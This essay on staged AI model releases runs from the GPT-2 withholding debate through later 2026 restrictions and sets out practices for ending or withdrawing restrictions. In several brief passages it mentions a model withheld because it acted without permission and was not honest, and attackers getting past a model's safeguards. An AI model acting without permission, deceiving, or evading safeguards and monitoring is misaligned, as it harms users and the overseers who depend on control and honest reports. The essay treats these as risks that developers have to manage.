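Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result is weak evidence of how credible readers would find unchecked text. An operation producing thousands of posts would rely on unchecked text.

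Cornell researchers then asked readers to rate the credibility of text from each version. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. It was sensible to consider the marginal risk, because anyone could already download the 774-million version, released in August. But credibility scores don't measure how many drafts are unusable, and a larger model can also help a propagandist by producing fewer of them.

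Detecting the text proved difficult. OpenAI estimated in August that a practical detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s in percentage terms. By November it had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so 84% of its alarms would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, 9% of its alarms would be false.

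The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which has a centre on terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda. This showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

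#### What others built

Two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience in language modelling, trained their own version of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published its weights before OpenAI did, so anyone could now get a model of that size. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tested. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text.

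Hugging Face, the University of Washington with the Allen Institute for AI, and the start-up AI21 Labs each followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger models. OpenAI could reasonably call this evidence that developers can coordinate, but the students' release shows that such coordination offers little protection when one capable group disagrees.

### The argument at the time

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, took the company's fear more seriously but set out the case for release. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that training GPT-2 in a month would take ten rented servers at about $5,300 each, and that trial and error might double the bill to around $100,000. A group with about $20,000 of its own equipment could do it in ten months.

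A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but many of the people who would have to resist it could not. Howard thought the best defence was to let a large community use the same tools to identify and answer disinformation. He also saw a benefit in delay, because replication would probably take at least a couple of months, giving people time to prepare. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

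The students' cost of $50,000 matched his estimate for computing, not counting trial and error. About six months passed before anyone published a full-size copy, longer than the minimum he gave, though some groups had private replicas earlier.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, opposed withholding more firmly. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Secrecy can protect people from destructive technologies, but he argued that familiarity protects them better from deceptive ones. Stalin could rewrite history with doctored photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little harm because everybody knows what it can do.

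This argument works better for one striking fake than for large amounts of ordinary text. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* warned that somebody could generate huge numbers of short, varied comments to fake public support. An official who reads 100,000 comments on a proposed rule may know that many are fake but be unable to tell which ones. Public awareness could even make matters worse if the official starts ignoring all the comments.

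Zhang accepted that a short delay might be justified, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to the way OpenAI had withheld the model, whether or not the decision was right, saying the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI had answered part of the criticism in advance by admitting that others could replicate the model and calling its decision an experiment. In its May update, it added partners who could check the danger and provided about 250,000 samples of output from each model for people studying detection. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version changed its mind. This plan was less definite than the date Zhang wanted, but better for safety, because OpenAI could still change course. Unlike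 the example plan above, it set no threshold for how serious the findings or misuse would have to be.

### What the GPT-2 episode can show

The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle whether the delay was needless or useful, because GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. As an invented example, suppose the chance of seeing no clear misuse by November was 90% if the model was harmless and 80% if the delay helped. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should then raise the probability of a needless delay only from 50% to 53%.

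People may also have misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing. OpenAI couldn't monitor downloaded copies, and by its own account, detectors weren't good enough to work alone. The November finding also came too early to cover public misuse of the full model, because OpenAI released that model in the same announcement. Comparing spam or propaganda before and after that date would be more informative, though other models were appearing at the same time.

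There is better evidence that the delay produced knowledge. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI's partners quantified threats that had been speculative. They could have done the same research after an immediate release, but OpenAI could not then have acted on the results. Being able to act on them had some value, even though OpenAI followed its original plan.

The delay was hardest to justify near the end. Larger language models had come out since August, and OpenAI wrote that it kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. That may have justified waiting a few weeks, but it wasn't the reason OpenAI gave in February. The episode shows that a developer can announce a restriction, review it in public and end it, but not whether the restriction prevented any harm.

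### How long restrictions have lasted

| Model | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | November 2019 | About nine months | OpenAI completed its staged plan |
| gpt-oss | July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | About three weeks | OpenAI finished further safety tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Nine weeks | Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model with hacking blocked |
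| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 days, or 19 until users had it back | The Commerce Department withdrew its order |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days | OpenAI released it after government testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Never released | 50 days until a successor | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The table isn't good evidence that restrictions are getting shorter, because it compares different things. The public never got Mythos Preview itself, and a government imposed the Fable 5 suspension. The table also makes restrictions look shorter than they are because it leaves out those that haven't ended, such as Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models.

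Customers can lose a lot even from a short restriction if the model would have been useful during it. Anthropic and Google released strong competitors between OpenAI's two public Astra releases, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the scores were about 57 for the old Astra, 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6.1 would have scored about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. If it would have, customers who used only OpenAI's models went without a gain of about five points for seven weeks, and those who could switch suppliers lost less.

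A delay with no fixed end date can still be short. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* (2025) reported that OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss indefinitely, but the company had a specific test to finish and released the model within a month.

### How endings go wrong

#### A temporary limit becomes permanent

A restriction can outlast its reason because nobody has to defend it. The clearest sign of this is a review date that passes without a decision. Another is a new reason for the restriction that appears just as the developer meets the original condition for lifting it.

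Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI set a similar limit on the model's successor eleven weeks later. This may be the right policy, since the ability to attack well-defended systems doesn't become harmless with time. But if a developer expects a limit to apply to every future model, it should call the limit permanent, so that excluded users can look for another supplier instead of waiting.

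To keep a restriction from continuing by default, the developer can require its supporters to renew it in writing at each review, with evidence gathered since the last review. If they don't, the decision should pass to the board within a fixed time.

#### A launch date overrides the conditions

Pressure to launch often leads to late changes to the test. For example, someone lowers a pass mark in the final week, shortens a test that was going badly, or calls a condition "substantially met". The developer should require someone outside the launch team to approve any such change, and should avoid announcing a public launch date until the model has met the conditions.

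The release of GPT-2 came close to this problem. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy, but it published the full model with one that reached about 95%. It had never made detection a condition of release, so it broke no promise. Further delay would also have achieved little, because students had already replicated the model. But a developer that considers a defence necessary should say so before the release, or explain why it has changed its mind.

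OpenAI did better with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back the day before its developer conference.

#### A rival's release removes the point

When people can get the same ability elsewhere, continuing to withhold a model may hurt only honest users. This point is reached when a substitute performs about as well on the task that raised concern and the attackers the developer fears can actually use it. A high score on a general index isn't enough to show that a model is such a substitute, and a hosted model doesn't qualify if its filters block those attackers.

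When a rival releases a comparable model, the developer should immediately review its restriction rather than lift it. If it withheld its model to prevent misuse and the rival's model is open-weight, the case for continuing the restriction is usually weak. If it withheld the model because the model acts without permission, the rival's release doesn't weaken that case, since customers would still face the same misconduct. For example, the release of Gemini 4 Carbon gave OpenAI a commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra sooner, but it didn't make Astra more honest.

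Falling training costs eventually have the same effect as a rival releasing a similar model. Willison (2024) described a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. A developer that withholds weights should therefore estimate at each review how much it would cost to replicate the model, even if no competitor has announced one.

#### Access grows faster than monitoring

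Suppose 10,000 users generate 100 misuse alerts a day, and the developer's staff can review 150. If the developer expands access to 100,000 users, they will generate about 1,000 alerts a day. The backlog of unread alerts will grow by 850 a day and reach about 25,500 after a month. Reported misuse may look stable, because staff find the same number of cases as before.

The developer should therefore track how long alerts wait for review as well as how many prove serious, and stop admitting users when the wait exceeds its limit. It can hire reviewers or improve the automated checks before admitting more. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also the company's first public model to reach its High level for AI self-improvement,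 the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Filters for hacking and biology don't cover that ability, so developers need to monitor it separately.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI couldn't withdraw GPT-2 after releasing the full model's weights in November 2019, but the developer of a hosted model can respond to problems in steps. It can stop admitting users, block one kind of request or send it to a weaker model, suspend a group of accounts, or switch the model off. If the model itself is misbehaving, the developer should first cut its access to tools and the internet, because blocking certain users' requests won't stop it.

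Switching a model off, even briefly, is very disruptive for its users. They have to move their software to another model, test it again and explain the change to their own customers. Most of this work is the same whether the model returns in two weeks or never. Researchers can also no longer repeat experiments that used the model.

As an invented example, suppose attackers have found a way past a model's safeguards and are doing $10 million of damage a week, and a repair will take two weeks. Switching the model off would prevent $20 million of damage, but 20,000 businesses would each spend $2,500 of staff time moving to another model, or $50 million in total. A narrow block that stops 80% of the attacks would prevent $16 million of damage and cost legitimate users $5 million, so it is much the better choice. Switching the model off would be better only if the attacks did more than about $112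 million of damage a week.

The developer can make that comparison only if it knows roughly how bad the attacks are. If it suspects something much worse, such as help with a biological weapon, it should switch off the affected ability for everyone at once and investigate afterwards. It can make the shutdown less disruptive by telling customers before launch what would trigger a withdrawal.

Withdrawing a model is a new restriction, so the developer should announce the withdrawal together with a review date and a condition for the model's return. Customers can then decide whether to wait or move their work permanently.
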